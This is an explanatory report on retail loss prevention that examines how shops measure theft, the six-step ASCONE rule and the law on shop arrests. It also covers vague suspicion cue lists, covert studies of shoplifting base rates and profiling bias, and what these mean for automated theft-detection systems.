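# What retail loss prevention shows about defining suspicion for automated monitoring

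## How shops look for thieves and where machines now take part

Loss prevention is the work that shops and their security staff do to reduce theft, fraud and other loss of stock, which the trade calls shrinkage. Most of it doesn't involve accusing anyone. Shops fix alarm tags to goods, lock some goods in cabinets, lay out aisles so that staff can see along them, mount cameras and post guards. The ECR Group (2016), a body of European retailers and manufacturers that studies stock loss, published a review of several decades of research on these measures. One industry veteran told the reviewer that "you cannot arrest your way out of a shrinkage problem". The review's main finding about strategy was that retailers increasingly try to deter thieves rather than catch them, because deterrence is cheaper and easier to manage.

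Deterrence still depends on someone watching and responding. A tag that sets off a door alarm achieves little if no one comes over, and false alarms have made the tags less credible. The evidence that cameras cut losses was inconclusive, though they made staff more confident about approaching customers who were behaving suspiciously. Someone still has to decide which customers those are, which is hard because petty thieves differ little from a shop's regular customers, according to *The Problem of Shoplifting*, a guide for American police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The guide also estimates that only about one theft in 150 leads to the thief being caught and the police taking action.

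### Shrink, and why the figures are rough

Retailers measure their losses as shrink (or shrinkage), usually the difference between the stock recorded in their books and the stock they can count. Shrink can result from theft by customers or staff, fraud by suppliers, pricing mistakes, and items that nobody scanned. Some companies also include damaged or out-of-date goods. A count shows how much is missing but gives almost no evidence of why. A missing item may have disappeared most of a year earlier, or never have arrived.

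The best-known American figures come from the *2023 Retail Security Survey* (2023) by the National Retail Federation, a trade association. The 177 retail brands that responded, which account for 22% of national sales, reported average shrink of 1.6% of sales in 2022. The Federation scaled this up to $112.1 billion for all US retail, but using the median of 1.4% would give about $98 billion. Respondents attributed 36% of the loss to theft by outsiders, 29% to theft by staff and 27% to errors and failures of process.

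Adrian Beck, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, argued in ASIS International's *Redefining Loss* (2017) that those percentages mostly reflect what loss prevention managers think the causes are, rather than measurements. His earlier study, the ECR Group's *Beyond Shrinkage* (2016), described two food retailers that calculated their loss rates differently. One included only unexplained losses, while the other added recorded waste and damage, which more than doubled its rate. Beck also noted that the American survey let respondents choose "unknown loss" as the explanation of their unknown loss. Estimates have long varied widely. *Preventing Retail Crime* (Geason and Wilson, 1992) collected estimates of the share of losses due to customer theft that ranged from 15% at one large American department store chain to as much as 60% in Australian department stores.

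Rough numbers of this kind can turn into confident claims, as one did in 2023. In *Organized Retail Crime* (2023), written with the risk firm K2 Integrity, the National Retail Federation originally claimed that organised theft accounted for nearly half of the industry's $94.5 billion of shrink in 2021. D'Innocenzio (2023), in *Retail group forced to correct ‘inaccurate’ report claiming organized retail crime accounts*, traced the claim to a K2 analyst, who had taken a figure of $45 billion from Senate testimony by the head of a coalition of retailers and police and compared it with the total from the Federation's survey. But $45 billion was also the Federation's own 2016 survey estimate for shrink from all causes. The Federation's vice president for asset protection said he could not confirm where the coalition had got its number, though the Federation told CBS News that it was the 2016 total.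 After journalists at a trade publication found the mistake, the Federation withdrew the claim at the end of November 2023 and removed any dollar estimate for organised theft.

In *Addressing the elephant in the room on organized retail crime* (2024), the National Retail Federation called the error incidental and maintained that retail crime was plainly rising. It may have been, but the withdrawn figure was never evidence either way. Retail Dive reported that the Federation then replaced its annual shrink study with one on theft and violence. Similar errors persist. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (Yagersew, 2026) gives $112.1 billion as the global retail industry's loss in 2023 and opens with the statement that theft alone costs the world over $100 billion a year. The Federation's $112.1 billion covered losses from all causes in the United States in 2022.

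Counting incidents does not solve the problem, because shops can count only the thefts they notice and often don't report those to the police. In the National Retail Federation's *Retailers See Fraud Schemes Evolve as Shoplifting Declines, NRF Study Finds* (2026), 63% of retailers said they report fewer than half of store thefts to the police. The same survey, of 66 companies, found that shoplifting incidents fell 12.4% during 2025. In Britain, Convenience Store (2026) reported 5.5 million *detected* incidents in a year.

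The share of shoppers who steal is the most important number for judging an accusation, but none of these figures measures it. Researchers have come closer by covertly following shoppers.

### From a glance to a record

Four decisions can lead from a shopper's arrival to a lasting accusation, and a different person may make each one. Someone picks the shopper out for closer attention, which this report calls watching. Someone interprets what the shopper then does. Someone may confront, detain or eject the shopper, which this report calls stopping. Someone may also record the incident, sometimes by adding the shopper's image and alleged conduct to a watchlist, a database of people whom a shop or its vendor wants to recognise on entry. Adding a person to a watchlist is called enrolment.

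Maya, an invented shopper, goes into a chemist's in January to buy lip balm, wearing a long padded coat. The shop has moved the lip balms, so she walks up and down the same aisle three times. The guard has memorised a cue list, a list of signs that are supposed to suggest theft, which includes loitering and bulky clothing. He starts watching her. If he also counts her race, age or apparent class against her, he is profiling. Being watched has not yet harmed Maya, but nobody is watching a man in the next aisle who is pocketing razor blades.

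The shopper finds the balms, takes last week's one out of her pocket to compare the ingredients, then puts the new one back on the shelf and the old one back in her pocket. A colleague at the camera screens looks up halfway through, sees her hand move from the shelf to her coat, and has to guess the rest. He is watching her because the guard thought she might steal, so theft is the first explanation he thinks of. Someone who had watched the whole sequence would have known she wasn't stealing, and someone who had seen the same two seconds without the guard's message might not have assumed she was.

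The guard meets the shopper at the door. She has a lip balm of a brand the shop sells, and no receipt. He takes this as proof of theft, although any honest owner of the lip balm would be in the same position. An act-based rule requires staff to have seen specified acts, such as taking an item and leaving without paying. It should protect her here, because nobody saw her take anything and keep it. But the guard relies on the clip and tells her not to come back. Many American retailers would not have let him stop her. In 2023, 41.4% of the National Retail Federation's respondents authorised no employee to stop or apprehend shoplifters, up from 37.9% the year before.

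Then the manager files a report with a still from the camera, the time and the words "theft, one lip balm, offender ejected". The report leaves out the coat, the missed half of the sequence and the absent receipt, so the theft looks like a fact. The next guard has a far better reason to watch Maya than the first one had. If shops share their records, the mistake can follow her to places she has never been. This can happen even if nobody stops her, because a shop that forbids its staff to confront anyone can still keep a file, and Maya then never learns that there is anything to dispute. Such record-keeping is growing. Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, plans to extend crime-reporting software to all 3,000 of its British shops, according to *Unul dintre cele mai mari lanțuri de supermarketuri din lume ia o* (Jucan, 2026).

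### Three kinds of machine

Face-matching software compares the faces of people entering a shop with those on a watchlist and alerts staff when two look similar enough. The software, instead of staff, chooses whom to watch, based on an earlier record. It can therefore mistake a stranger for Maya, or recognise Maya correctly and still direct staff to an innocent woman. In 2023 only 3% of the Federation's respondents had fully introduced face recognition. By July 2026 it was running in 55 Sainsbury's supermarkets, with up to 150 more planned by Christmas (Retail Gazette, *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting*, 2026). It was also running in some Californian branches of Grocery Outlet (Yu, *Grocery Outlet uses facial recognition technology at some Bay Area stores to*, 2026).

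Video models that detect theft gestures analyze shoppers' movements, not their identities. Engineers train them on store footage to recognize patterns such as a hand moving an item into a bag, and staff then get an alert on their phones. The models take over both the watching and the first interpretation of what the shopper did. Yagersew names the vendor Veesion as the market leader, with its system in more than 5,000 stores and training footage collected since 2018.

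A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. A shop can send it a few frames and ask whether the person is hiding something, without training it on theft. The VLM takes over interpretation, the step at which Maya's camera operator went wrong. In Yagersew's system, called Paza, simpler software first picks out anyone who has been in view for at least three seconds and who also stands within about arm's reach of an object, has a hand near the torso, or seems to have picked something up. That describes nearly everyone who shops. Yagersew intends this filter to be permissive and leaves the VLM to sort the innocent from the rest. The VLM gets five frames and must answer "confirmed", "uncertain" or "normal". Both of the first two answers send an alert, so a shopper can be flagged even when the VLM is unsure.

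Staff still make all the stops and do most of the enrolment. But a guard who gets an alert starts from a conclusion they didn't reach themselves, much as the man at the camera screens did.

### How often a flag is wrong

To test any of this, a researcher needs examples with known answers. The answer attached to an example, such as "shoplifting" or "normal", is its label. Yagersew tested the VLM part of Paza on 169 short clips recorded in a controlled setting, with these results:

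| Label on the clip | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoplifting | 51 | 35 | 86 |
| Normal | 6 | 77 | 83 |

Recall is the share of real thefts that the system flags (51 of 86, or 59.3%). The false positive rate is the share of innocent shoppers or clips that it flags (6 of 83, or 7.2%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (51 of 57, or 89.5%). The base rate is the share of shoppers who steal or, in a test, the share of clips that contain a theft (here 86 of 169, or about 51%).

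People easily confuse the false positive rate with precision because both concern false alarms. The difference lies in who is being counted. For the false positive rate, one starts from all the innocent people and asks how many the system flagged. For precision, one starts from the flagged people and asks how many were guilty, which is what a guard holding an alert wants to know. The two are linked through the base rate:

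precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1−b))

Here r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. The numerator, r·b, is the share of all shoppers who steal and get flagged, and f·(1−b) is the share of all shoppers who are innocent and get flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two. With the figures from the table, the formula again gives 89.5%.

When the base rate of theft, b, is small, almost everyone is innocent, so even a low false positive rate, f, flags many innocent people. An alert is more likely right than wrong only if f is smaller than r·b/(1−b), where r is recall. For small b, this threshold is roughly r·b. Precision measured on a set of clips, half of which show theft, therefore doesn't carry over to a shop where few people steal.

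The false-alarm rate per shopper can be well above the rate per clip, because Paza can send the same person to the VLM again after ten seconds, giving a long visit many chances of a false alarm. All these measures also depend on accurate labels. Labels on staged footage can be trusted because the person filming knew what the actor was doing. In a shop's own files, the label is whatever the manager wrote, so Maya's clip would be labelled "shoplifting" and a model that flagged her would be counted as correct.

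### What the evidence has to settle

Staff are biased, in the sense used here, if they suspect innocent people of one group more often than innocent people of another. The first question is whether automated systems inherit that bias. A gesture model could pick it up from footage that guards selected and labelled, a watchlist from the people staff chose to enrol, and a VLM from general training images and text that were not collected for use in shops.

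A model might be more biased against some groups than the staff it learned from. Even if it is equally biased, it might do more harm, because it monitors every shopper in every branch all day, while a guard can follow only a few, and because its alerts lead to new records that someone may use to train the next model.

The cleanest way to detect the bias from outside is a matched test, in which the cases differ in a single trait, such as the person's apparent race, so any difference in the answers must come from that trait. This is fairly easy to do with a vision-language model and a set of edited pictures. It is much harder in a working shop, because staff seldom learn whether the people they let go had stolen anything, and a shopper whom they followed because of an alert may never know there was one.

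## What store rules and training say counts as suspicious

Shops rarely publish their security manuals, but trainers, consultants, police forces and regulators publish guidance for shop staff. This guidance shows how the trade defines suspicion in writing, but not what guards do in practice. It says that someone must have seen a shopper do specific things before staff stop them, while the reasons it gives for watching a shopper are mostly impressions.

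### Six things a guard must see

British guards learn their act-based rule as ASCONE, which stands for approach, selection, conceal or carry, unbroken observation, non-payment and exit. In Human Focus' *How ASCONE Can Prevent Shoplifting & Avoid Wrongful Arrests*, a training company tells guards to work through all six before they approach anyone. American store detectives learn nearly the same sequence, which the security consultant Chris McGoey calls "universally accepted" in Crime Doctor's *Shoplifting Probable Cause*. Each step eliminates an innocent explanation:

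| Step | What the guard must see | Innocent explanation it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approach | The shopper reaches the shelf without already holding the item or taking it from a bag or pocket | The item is the shopper's own, brought in to compare, return or exchange |
| Selection | The shopper picks the item up from the display | The item fell into the trolley by accident |
| Conceal or carry | The shopper hides the item, walks off with it, wears it or eats it | The shopper only handled it |
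| Unbroken observation | The item never leaves the guard's sight | The shopper put it down again |
| Non-payment | The shopper goes past the tills without paying for it | The shopper paid in a way that is easy to miss, such as telling the cashier about a chocolate bar already eaten |
| Exit | The shopper leaves the shop | The shopper still meant to pay |

The camera operator who looked up halfway through Maya's lip balm comparison had seen neither the approach nor the selection. The approach step may be the most valuable of the six. *Cutting the Loss to Shoplifting* (Holcomb, 1973), a University of Iowa guide for merchants, describes a store detective who saw an elderly woman look over some men's trousers, roll up a pair, glance around and hide it under her shawl. She then went behind a rack, moved the trousers to a shopping bag and walked out. The trousers were her husband's, a new pair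 she had brought in to match the size because she couldn't speak or read English, and embarrassment made her furtive. The detective could have ticked off every later step in good faith, and only someone who had seen her arrive with the trousers would have known she hadn't stolen them.

British trainers have worded this step loosely. In Human Focus's version, the guard sees a person "suspiciously approach" a shelf, and in London Security College's *Understanding S.A.F.E.R and A.S.C.O.N.E*, the customer approaches an item "in a suspicious way". The step should establish that the shopper arrived without the item, but this wording replaces that fact with the guard's impression. Michael Neary's *Retail Loss Prevention Training Manual*, written for Irish retailers, omits the approach and starts at selection.

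Trainers also disagree about whether guards should act before or after a shopper leaves the store. Human Focus and Neary want guards to wait until the shopper is outside. London Security College teaches them to step in just before the shopper leaves, because most guards have no insurance to work beyond the premises. Under the College's rule, guards could stop a shopper who has only paused at the door to look for her purse, while under the other rule they would wait until she had left.

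### The law behind the rule

Many American states give shops a merchant's privilege, a defence against lawsuits by people they detained on suspicion of theft. In Massachusetts, the defence covers a shop that detains a person in a reasonable manner, for a reasonable time, on "reasonable grounds". In *Coblyn v. Kennedy's Inc* (1971), the state's Supreme Judicial Court had to decide what "reasonable grounds" meant.

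In March 1965, Marius Coblyn, who was 70, bought a sports coat at a Boston store. While trying on coats he had taken off his ascot, a broad neck scarf, and put it in his pocket. He went downstairs, and at the exit he took the ascot out and tied it. An employee named Goss stopped him just outside, asked where he had got the scarf, gripped his arm and told him he had better see the manager. Upstairs, the salesman confirmed that the ascot was Coblyn's. The upset caused a heart attack that put Coblyn in hospital, and a jury awarded him $12,500. This is the account most favourable to Coblyn, which the judges had to assume when the store challenged the verdict.

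The judges rejected the store's argument that Goss's honest and strong suspicion was enough. They reasoned that this test would make a shopper's liberty depend on a shopkeeper's "inarticulate hunches" and give merchants more power than the police. Grounds are reasonable only if the facts would persuade a prudent and cautious person. The statute of the time also presumed reasonable grounds where a shopper had concealed unpurchased goods, but this did not help the store because Coblyn had bought his ascot at another shop.

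Massachusetts General Court's *Section 94B* still provides the defence, and now also covers innkeepers and theft from staff or other customers. By contrast, Bildfell reports in *Shopkeeper's Privilege* that many Canadian courts have held that reasonable grounds don't justify a citizen's arrest unless someone actually committed an offence.

England and Wales have no special privilege for merchants. Section 24A of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* allows anyone to arrest a person who is committing an indictable offence (one the Crown Court can try, such as theft) or whom they reasonably suspect of committing one. After the event, anyone may arrest the culprit or a reasonable suspect, but only where an offence "has been committed". If nobody stole anything, this second power does not apply, however reasonable the guard's suspicion. A guard who waits until the shopper is outside, as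 ASCONE advises, may have to rely on that power. The arrest must also seem necessary, for example to stop the person making off before the police arrive, and it must seem impracticable for a police officer to make the arrest instead.

The Security Industry Authority, which licenses guards, confirmed in *Whether SIA licence holders can use force against shoplifters* (2025) that guards have no powers beyond those of other citizens. Its training content describes arrest as a last resort and warns that a false arrest can lead to a civil or criminal case against the guard personally.

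On both sides of the Atlantic, the legal test is looser than the trade's rule. McGoey notes that most American states don't require all six steps, and that several allow a shop to detain someone as soon as they have concealed an item. The trade is stricter because mistakes are expensive. Neary asks retailers to decide on an approach "knowing the financial and reputational cost of a false arrest", and sums up his advice as "IF IN DOUBT LET IT OUT!" A guard who has seen all six steps also has something to tell a court, which Goss apparently lacked.

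The British trainer Ian Kirke thinks the ASCONE rule is too strict. He argues that a guard in a busy shop can rarely keep a thief in unbroken view, and he compares meeting the whole rule to winning the lottery. A guard who notices the outline of a frozen turkey under someone's jumper can't satisfy the selection step, because he didn't see the person take it from the freezer. Kirke reports that managers often ignore or blur the rule as a result. He would let staff challenge anyone who, on the balance of probabilities, looks like a thief, and use the elements of ASCONE as supporting evidence.

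Kirke is probably right that the rule has low recall, but it deliberately accepts many missed thefts to keep false accusations rare. His remedy is weaker. He expects it to defeat any claim that staff stopped someone because of sex, religion or colour, but such bias would most easily enter through a judgement that something "looks like" theft. A guard can check whether he saw a hand take a bottle from the shelf, but he can't check in the same way whether he would have found the scene just as suspicious with a different person in it.

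### The cues for watching

Holcomb's guide lists people whom staff should regard with suspicion. The list includes customers who avoid clerks or watch the staff, as well as anyone with a shopping bag or bulky clothing, anyone who walks clumsily, women without a purse, and juveniles. Another heading is "People Who Act Differently in Any Way". Holcomb acknowledged that honest customers often share these characteristics, but wrote that shoplifters have more of them or have them to a greater degree.

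The lists look much the same half a century later. *Theft From Shops*, by the British police's National Business Crime Centre, includes heavy coats in warm weather, nervousness, repeated refusals of help and frequent visits without a purchase. *Shoplifting*, police advice from the City of Florissant, Missouri, adds loitering, unusual walks, an arm in a sling, pushchairs, and customers who keep sales staff busy fetching things from the stockroom. Nobody reports how many honest shoppers show the same signs.

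Some of the cues are also opposites. Florissant's list covers shoppers who want no assistance and shoppers who want a lot of it, as well as those who show no interest in the goods and those who fuss over them. Holcomb wanted staff to notice people dressed worse or better than the usual customer. If each of the 18 entries on Florissant's list fitted only one honest shopper in twenty, independently of the others, about 60% of honest shoppers would fit at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁸).

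A rough calculation shows how weak a single cue can be. McGoey says in Crime Doctor's *Shoplifter Profiling* that a trained officer scans thousands of customers a day and judges 99% of them legitimate. That impression gives a working base rate of 1%, or 10 thieves among 1,000 shoppers. The calculation generously assumes that all 10 thieves show the cue. The shares of honest shoppers who also show it, given below, are invented for illustration.

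| Cue | Honest shoppers who fit it | Assumed share of honest shoppers | Honest shoppers flagged, of 990 | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large bag | People who have been to other shops, parents with nappies to carry, anyone going home by bus | 20% | 198 | 5% |
| Loitering | People comparing prices, waiting for a friend or unable to find something | 10% | 99 | 9% |
| Nervousness | People who are ill, anxious, late, embarrassed by a purchase or aware that a guard is watching | 5% | about 50 | 17% |

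At this base rate, a flag would be right at least half the time only if the cue fit no more than about one honest shopper in 99. But a cue can help guards decide whom to watch even if most of the people it flags are honest. If it raised the chance of theft from 1% to 17%, it would be a sensible guide to where a guard should spend the next ten minutes. That depends on thieves showing the cue much more often than other people do, and none of these lists contains evidence that they do.

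Holcomb's answer was to look for several cues together. This works if the cues are separate evidence, but they often have one cause. A 15-year-old who comes in after school with friends, wearing a baggy coat and carrying a rucksack, and wanders about without buying anything matches four or five entries because of being 15, so adding up the cues counts the shopper's age several times.

Some of the signs staff are told to look for also fit poor customers. Neary tells staff to look out for old, well-used shopping bags, especially ones with worn handles, because thieves reuse bags they have lined with foil to defeat security tags. People who can't afford a new bag also reuse old ones. McGoey, who insists that professionals profile conduct, gives tattered shoes in a self-service shoe department as an example of a suspicious sign, but people with tattered shoes are also the most likely to need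 new ones. A shop should also expect customers who are waiting for a price to fall to visit often without buying.

Several cues can also be signs of injury or illness. Florissant's list includes an unusual walk, a sling, repeated rubbing of the neck and frequent trips to the washroom. The National Business Crime Centre mentions sweating and shaking, and Neary mentions avoiding eye contact, which is common among autistic people. The Florissant and Holcomb lists both treat apparent pregnancy as a possible disguise for stolen goods, and Holcomb advised merchants to look at the blankets around babies.

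These lists rarely mention race, but it can enter through Holcomb's "People Who Don't Look Like Your Usual Customers", or through nervousness and watching the staff, since shoppers whom guards often follow have good reason for both. McGoey condemns racial profiling and describes a department store whose security staff had a radio code for the arrival of a Black shopper. Yet he objects to watching people "solely" because of their race, which leaves room for race as one factor among several. Telling people to use behaviour instead may not be enough, since observers in one study, described in the next section, still profiled after researchers told them to rely on cues.

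### Strict about stopping, vague about watching

Britain's national occupational standards, which set out what a competent worker must know and do, give more detail on making an arrest than on deciding whom to watch. Skills for Security's *Arrest people suspected of committing an offence* (2020) requires a guard to confirm that there is sufficient and valid evidence, use only reasonable force, identify witnesses, respect the detainee's rights, protect the evidence and know the implications of a wrongful arrest. Skills for Security's *Detect loss and theft in retail environments* (2020) has one line on knowing whom to watch, "how to spot suspicious behaviour", with no definition.

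Licence training doesn't fill the gap. In August 2026 the regulator, the Security Industry Authority, published new draft syllabuses. Its *Draft specification* (2026) for guards has sessions on queues, drugs, searching and patrolling, but none on shop theft. The draft for camera operators includes recognising different types of incident, but has no objective on what makes a person suspicious. The draft of the knowledge common to all licences covers suspicious activity only in the session on terrorism. It also covers unconscious bias, neurodiversity and equality law, so trainees will learn that they mustn't discriminate, but not what to look for in a shop. Employers may cover this in their own briefings, which outsiders seldom see.

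Pearson (2021), an examining body, defined suspicious activity for trainee camera operators as any observed behaviour that could indicate terrorism, such as loitering, avoiding security staff or wearing the wrong clothes for the season. These cues closely resemble the shoplifting cues, although the two offences have little in common. Both sets describe someone who seems out of place. An American course, 247 Guard Training's *Observation & Documentation*, calls this behaviour "different from a normal person", which leaves guards to judge from their own experience what is normal.

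There is a reasonable case for combining a loose filter with a strict test, because the test will clear innocent people the filter picks out. Hong Kong's competency standard, HKQF's *Identify and watch suspicious customers*, explicitly combines the two. Staff pick out people by cues such as a thick coat that doesn't suit the weather, then watch for specific acts, such as hiding a product or swapping a price tag. McGoey adds that most shoppers never notice the watching if trained people do it.

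However, the strict test can clear or catch only the people guards apply it to. If guards watch mostly teenagers, the thieves they catch will be mostly teenagers, even if the guards follow the procedure perfectly. The records will then seem to confirm that youth is a good cue for suspicion.

The strict six-step test doesn't govern everything that can happen to a suspect. The National Business Crime Centre advises shops that they may ban anyone they believe has stolen or poses a *risk* of stealing, and that members of a watch scheme should inform other businesses. No one has to have seen the person select an item or leave the store. Holcomb told merchants to get "bums" out of the store as soon as possible, arguing that a store isn't a truly public place. The six steps protect people against detention, for which they can sue, but give little protection against being ejected or put on a watchlist.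 The balance may shift further from detention toward these other measures. London Loves Business' *New retail strategy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Security Industry Federation, a British trade body, advised guards to observe and report instead of intervening.

Older store rules already limit what staff can do in response to a machine's alert. Neary tells staff never to act on third-party information, and never to make an arrest because a security gate sounds, since tags from other shops and some medical devices can set it off. Holcomb observed that very few store detectives would stop someone on another employee's word. An alert from a face-matching system or a video model is also third-party information, so under Neary's rule it could justify a closer look but never a stop.

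### Hard cases for the rule

The conceal-or-carry step used to single out unusual behaviour, but many honest shoppers now put goods straight into their own reusable bags. London Security College warns that seeing this doesn't confirm theft. The step still shows that the shopper has the item, but it gives almost no evidence of intent. In the American states where concealment alone permits detention, a shop that read the law literally could stop a customer for putting goods in a canvas bag on her way to the till.

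McGoey advises guards to ask the cashier whether the shopper paid for the item, but at a self-checkout there may be no cashier to ask. A guard a few metres away can see a tin pass over the scanner but not whether the machine registered it, so confirming non-payment also requires the transaction record. Even then, a shopper who honestly fails to notice a missed scan will meet all six steps. The steps show that goods left the store unpaid for, but intent still has to be inferred. Holcomb described a 14-year-old who put on new shoes from a sale table, hid his old ones and walked out of the store. He said he was taking the outside route to show his parents, who were in the main shoe department, and a jury believed him.

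If a shopper pockets a lipstick, then loses her nerve and leaves it among the shampoos, according to Human Focus no crime has taken place and the guard has nothing to act on. Holcomb, writing about Iowa's shoplifting law in 1973, concluded that a thief who dropped a concealed item as staff approached did not go free by getting rid of it. A clip of the hand entering the pocket would look the same under both views, so someone who labels it "shoplifting" is making a legal judgment as well as a visual one.

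**A moment out of sight.** If a guard loses sight of a shopper, even briefly, the rule is to let the shopper go, because the item may be back on a shelf. McGoey suggests turning up a radio nearby, or calling security to the shopper's department over the loudspeakers, so that a thief will abandon the goods. This does little harm to an innocent shopper unless she realises that the announcement is about her. Staff can't watch shoppers in fitting rooms, so they check the room beforehand, count the garments in and out, and search the room afterwards for anything left behind.

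Video systems constantly lose sight of people as they move behind shelves, behind other shoppers and between cameras. Paza's VLM gets five frames, which can't establish unbroken observation even if each one clearly shows a hand or a bag. Developers can list the acts to look for in a VLM's prompt, as later tests do, but the model still has to infer what happened between frames.

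## Covert observation of shoppers: who steals and who gets watched

A shop's files on the people it has caught are a poor test of its cue list, because they cover only people whom staff chose to watch, saw stealing and decided to write up. Criminologists have tried to avoid this selection bias by following shoppers picked at random, most of whom a guard would not have chosen to watch.

### Why arrest records cannot show who steals

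The German sociologist Erhard Blankenburg, in *The Selectivity of Legal Sanctions* (1976), traced about 400 shoplifters caught by a department store and a supermarket chain in Freiburg through the files of shops, police, prosecutors and courts. In late 1966, at the urging of the police, both firms decided to report everyone they caught. They caught 89 people in the first three months of 1966 and 84 in the same months of 1967, but the number they reported rose from 29 to 57. Newspapers wrote of "an alarming rise", although only the reporting had changed. The prosecutor and courts dropped none of the 1966 cases for lack of evidence but 8% of the 1967 cases, probably because managers had not reported doubtful cases before the change.

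The typical thief in the files also differs by stage. People aged 25 to 64 made up 56% of those caught, 65% of those the shops reported and 68% of those who received a penalty. Foreigners made up 8% of those caught but 15% of those penalised. The shops reported 77% of the foreigners they caught and 55% of the Germans. Among people who had taken goods worth less than five marks, they still reported more of the foreigners (60%) than of the Germans (44%). The outcome at the reporting stage was known for only 30 foreigners, so the sizes of these gaps are rough.

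Even the 8% depends on whom the detectives watched. Blankenburg cites a 1964 study by Cameron, who reported that store detectives singled out Black people and people with big bags or wide coats. Blankenburg leaves open whether these habits come from prejudice or experience, since either would make the records selective.

The records also cover very few thefts, about one in 150 by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's estimate. Blankenburg reports that 89 of 220 vocational students surveyed in Giessen admitted to stealing from a shop, and that the police had known about four of them. With so few caught, a modest difference in how closely guards watch two groups could easily outweigh any real difference in how often those groups steal.

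If researchers instead choose shoppers by a rule that ignores how they look, and follow each one from entrance to exit, the share who steal estimates the base rate of theft. Researchers can also compare thieves with honest shoppers, who are missing from arrest files. Observers no longer choose whom to watch, though they still have to notice the theft.

### Two English department stores

In August 1981 two observers spent three weeks in a small department store in Peterborough. They picked 503 shoppers at random as they came in and followed them until they left, noting the time, the money spent, and the sex, race and estimated age of each shopper and any companions. Nine people (1.8%) took at least one item without paying, and store detectives caught none of them.

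Buckle and Farrington (1994), in *Measuring Shoplifting by Systematic Observation*, repeated the study in Bedford, where six of 502 shoppers stole (1.2%). They give the Peterborough sample as 486, which raises its rate to 1.9%. Because so few shoppers stole, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 0.9% to 3.4% for Peterborough and 0.5% to 2.6% for Bedford, and the two shops may well have had the same rate. Despite these low rates, Buckle and Farrington estimated that each store lost over 500 items a week.

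Men stole more often than women in both towns. The age pattern differed, with theft most common among people over 55 in Peterborough and among those aged 17 to 25 in Bedford. These patterns deserve little weight because they come from only nine thieves in Peterborough and six in Bedford. None of the 24 apparent juveniles in Peterborough stole anything, but this is weak evidence that juveniles steal less than other shoppers. If they had stolen at the store's average rate, there would still have been about a 65% chance of seeing no thefts among 24 of them.

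The thieves generally took small, cheap items and looked around carefully before putting them in a pocket or bag. This seems to fit one of the most common entries on the cue lists, but the Peterborough observers wrote detailed accounts of behaviour only for people who stole. Honest shoppers also look around, for a price, a companion or someone to ask, and nobody can calculate the cue's precision without knowing how many did. Most of the thieves also bought something, possibly to allay suspicion.

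Visits averaged 7 minutes in Peterborough and 10.4 minutes in Bedford. A guard who had learned in Peterborough how long people normally stay would have thought many Bedford shoppers were loitering.

### A year of cameras in an Atlanta drugstore

The largest of these studies used cameras instead of observers on the shop floor. Dabney, Hollinger and Dugan (2004, *Who Actually Steals?*) watched 1,365 shoppers by closed-circuit television over a year in a suburban drugstore in Atlanta and recorded each one on a standard form. They saw 8.5% of the shoppers steal, or about 116 people.

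This is nearly five times the Peterborough rate, but the two rates cover different groups of shoppers. The Atlanta researchers planned to observe every third shopper who was dressed in a way that would allow them to hide goods, which would have excluded someone in a T-shirt and running shorts. The Peterborough observers chose shoppers at random, whatever they were wearing. The rate among all the drugstore's customers depends on how many wore concealing clothes and how often the others stole. If a fifth of customers wore such clothes and nobody else stole, the overall rate would be 1.7%, about the same as in Peterborough. If everyone else stole just as often, it would be 8.5%.

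Clothing is one of several differences. A drugstore sells many small, expensive things. The cameras ran all year instead of just in August, when fewer people wear coats, and the stores were in different countries. Nobody knows how much of the gap each difference explains.

Hollinger gave more of the results in the University of Florida's *Study shows shoplifters more readily identified by behavior, not race* (2005). Black and Hispanic shoppers were no more likely to steal than white shoppers. Men stole more often than women, contrary to the trade's old rule of thumb. Thieves were most commonly between 35 and 54, and most in that age group had jobs and stole things their household budgets didn't cover. Hispanic women had the highest rate of theft, more than seven times that of white women. The study had only about 116 thieves across all combinations of race and sex, so that last result is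 weak evidence about Hispanic women in other shops.

If most thieves are middle-aged, that may be because most customers are. Before treating age as a reason for suspicion, a guard would need to know whether middle-aged customers are more likely to steal than customers of other ages.

Dabney and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each factor was linked to theft while holding the others constant. Shoppers' behaviour predicted theft better than their demographic traits did. The study's profile of a thief also differed from the one in official apprehension data, and the researchers concluded that security staff and police were targeting the wrong people.

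The strongest behavioural sign that Hollinger mentioned was leaving without buying anything. Shoppers who did so were six times as likely to be thieves. If half the customers in the sample bought nothing, an overall theft rate of 8.5% would mean that about 2.4% of buyers and 14.6% of non-buyers stole, so roughly six out of seven non-buyers would still be honest. Under the same assumptions, in a shop where 1.5% of customers steal, about 2.6% of non-buyers would be thieves. The sign also comes too late to help a guard decide whom to watch, because it isn't clear that a shopper is leaving without buying until they reach the door.

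Most of the thieves Buckle and Farrington observed bought something, though thieves could still be less likely to do so than honest shoppers. Even so, a guard who stopped watching anyone who joined the queue for the till would have missed most of the thieves in the English stores.

### Observers who were told to ignore race

Early in the Atlanta project, the researchers noticed that their observers were more likely to follow shoppers who matched the observers' idea of a thief, so they extended the research to look for profiling. The observers had training, instructions not to use demographic traits, and a standard form that directed them to select people by behaviour alone. *Impact of Implicit Stereotyping on Offender Profiling* (Dabney, Dugan and colleagues, 2006) reports that the observers still followed a disproportionate number of non-white adolescent males.

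This account includes two rules for selecting shoppers. Taking every third shopper in concealing clothes leaves an observer little to decide except whether the clothes qualify. Choosing people by behaviour gives the observer far more discretion, since they have to judge which behaviour counts. In 2016, Dabney, Dugan and colleagues wrote that cost had led them to change the design midway, which compromised the random selection and meant they had to correct statistically for the observers' bias. The change was probably from counting to behaviour. Following every third shopper means spending hours on people who do nothing unusual, so a research team short of money might let observers pick shoppers who seemed more likely to steal.

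This complicates the findings from 2004. If the observers had some skill, any of the 1,365 shoppers they picked for looking suspicious would tend to push the 8.5% theft rate further above the rate for ordinary customers. The comparison between races is harder to interpret, because watching a group too much can make its members look more honest.

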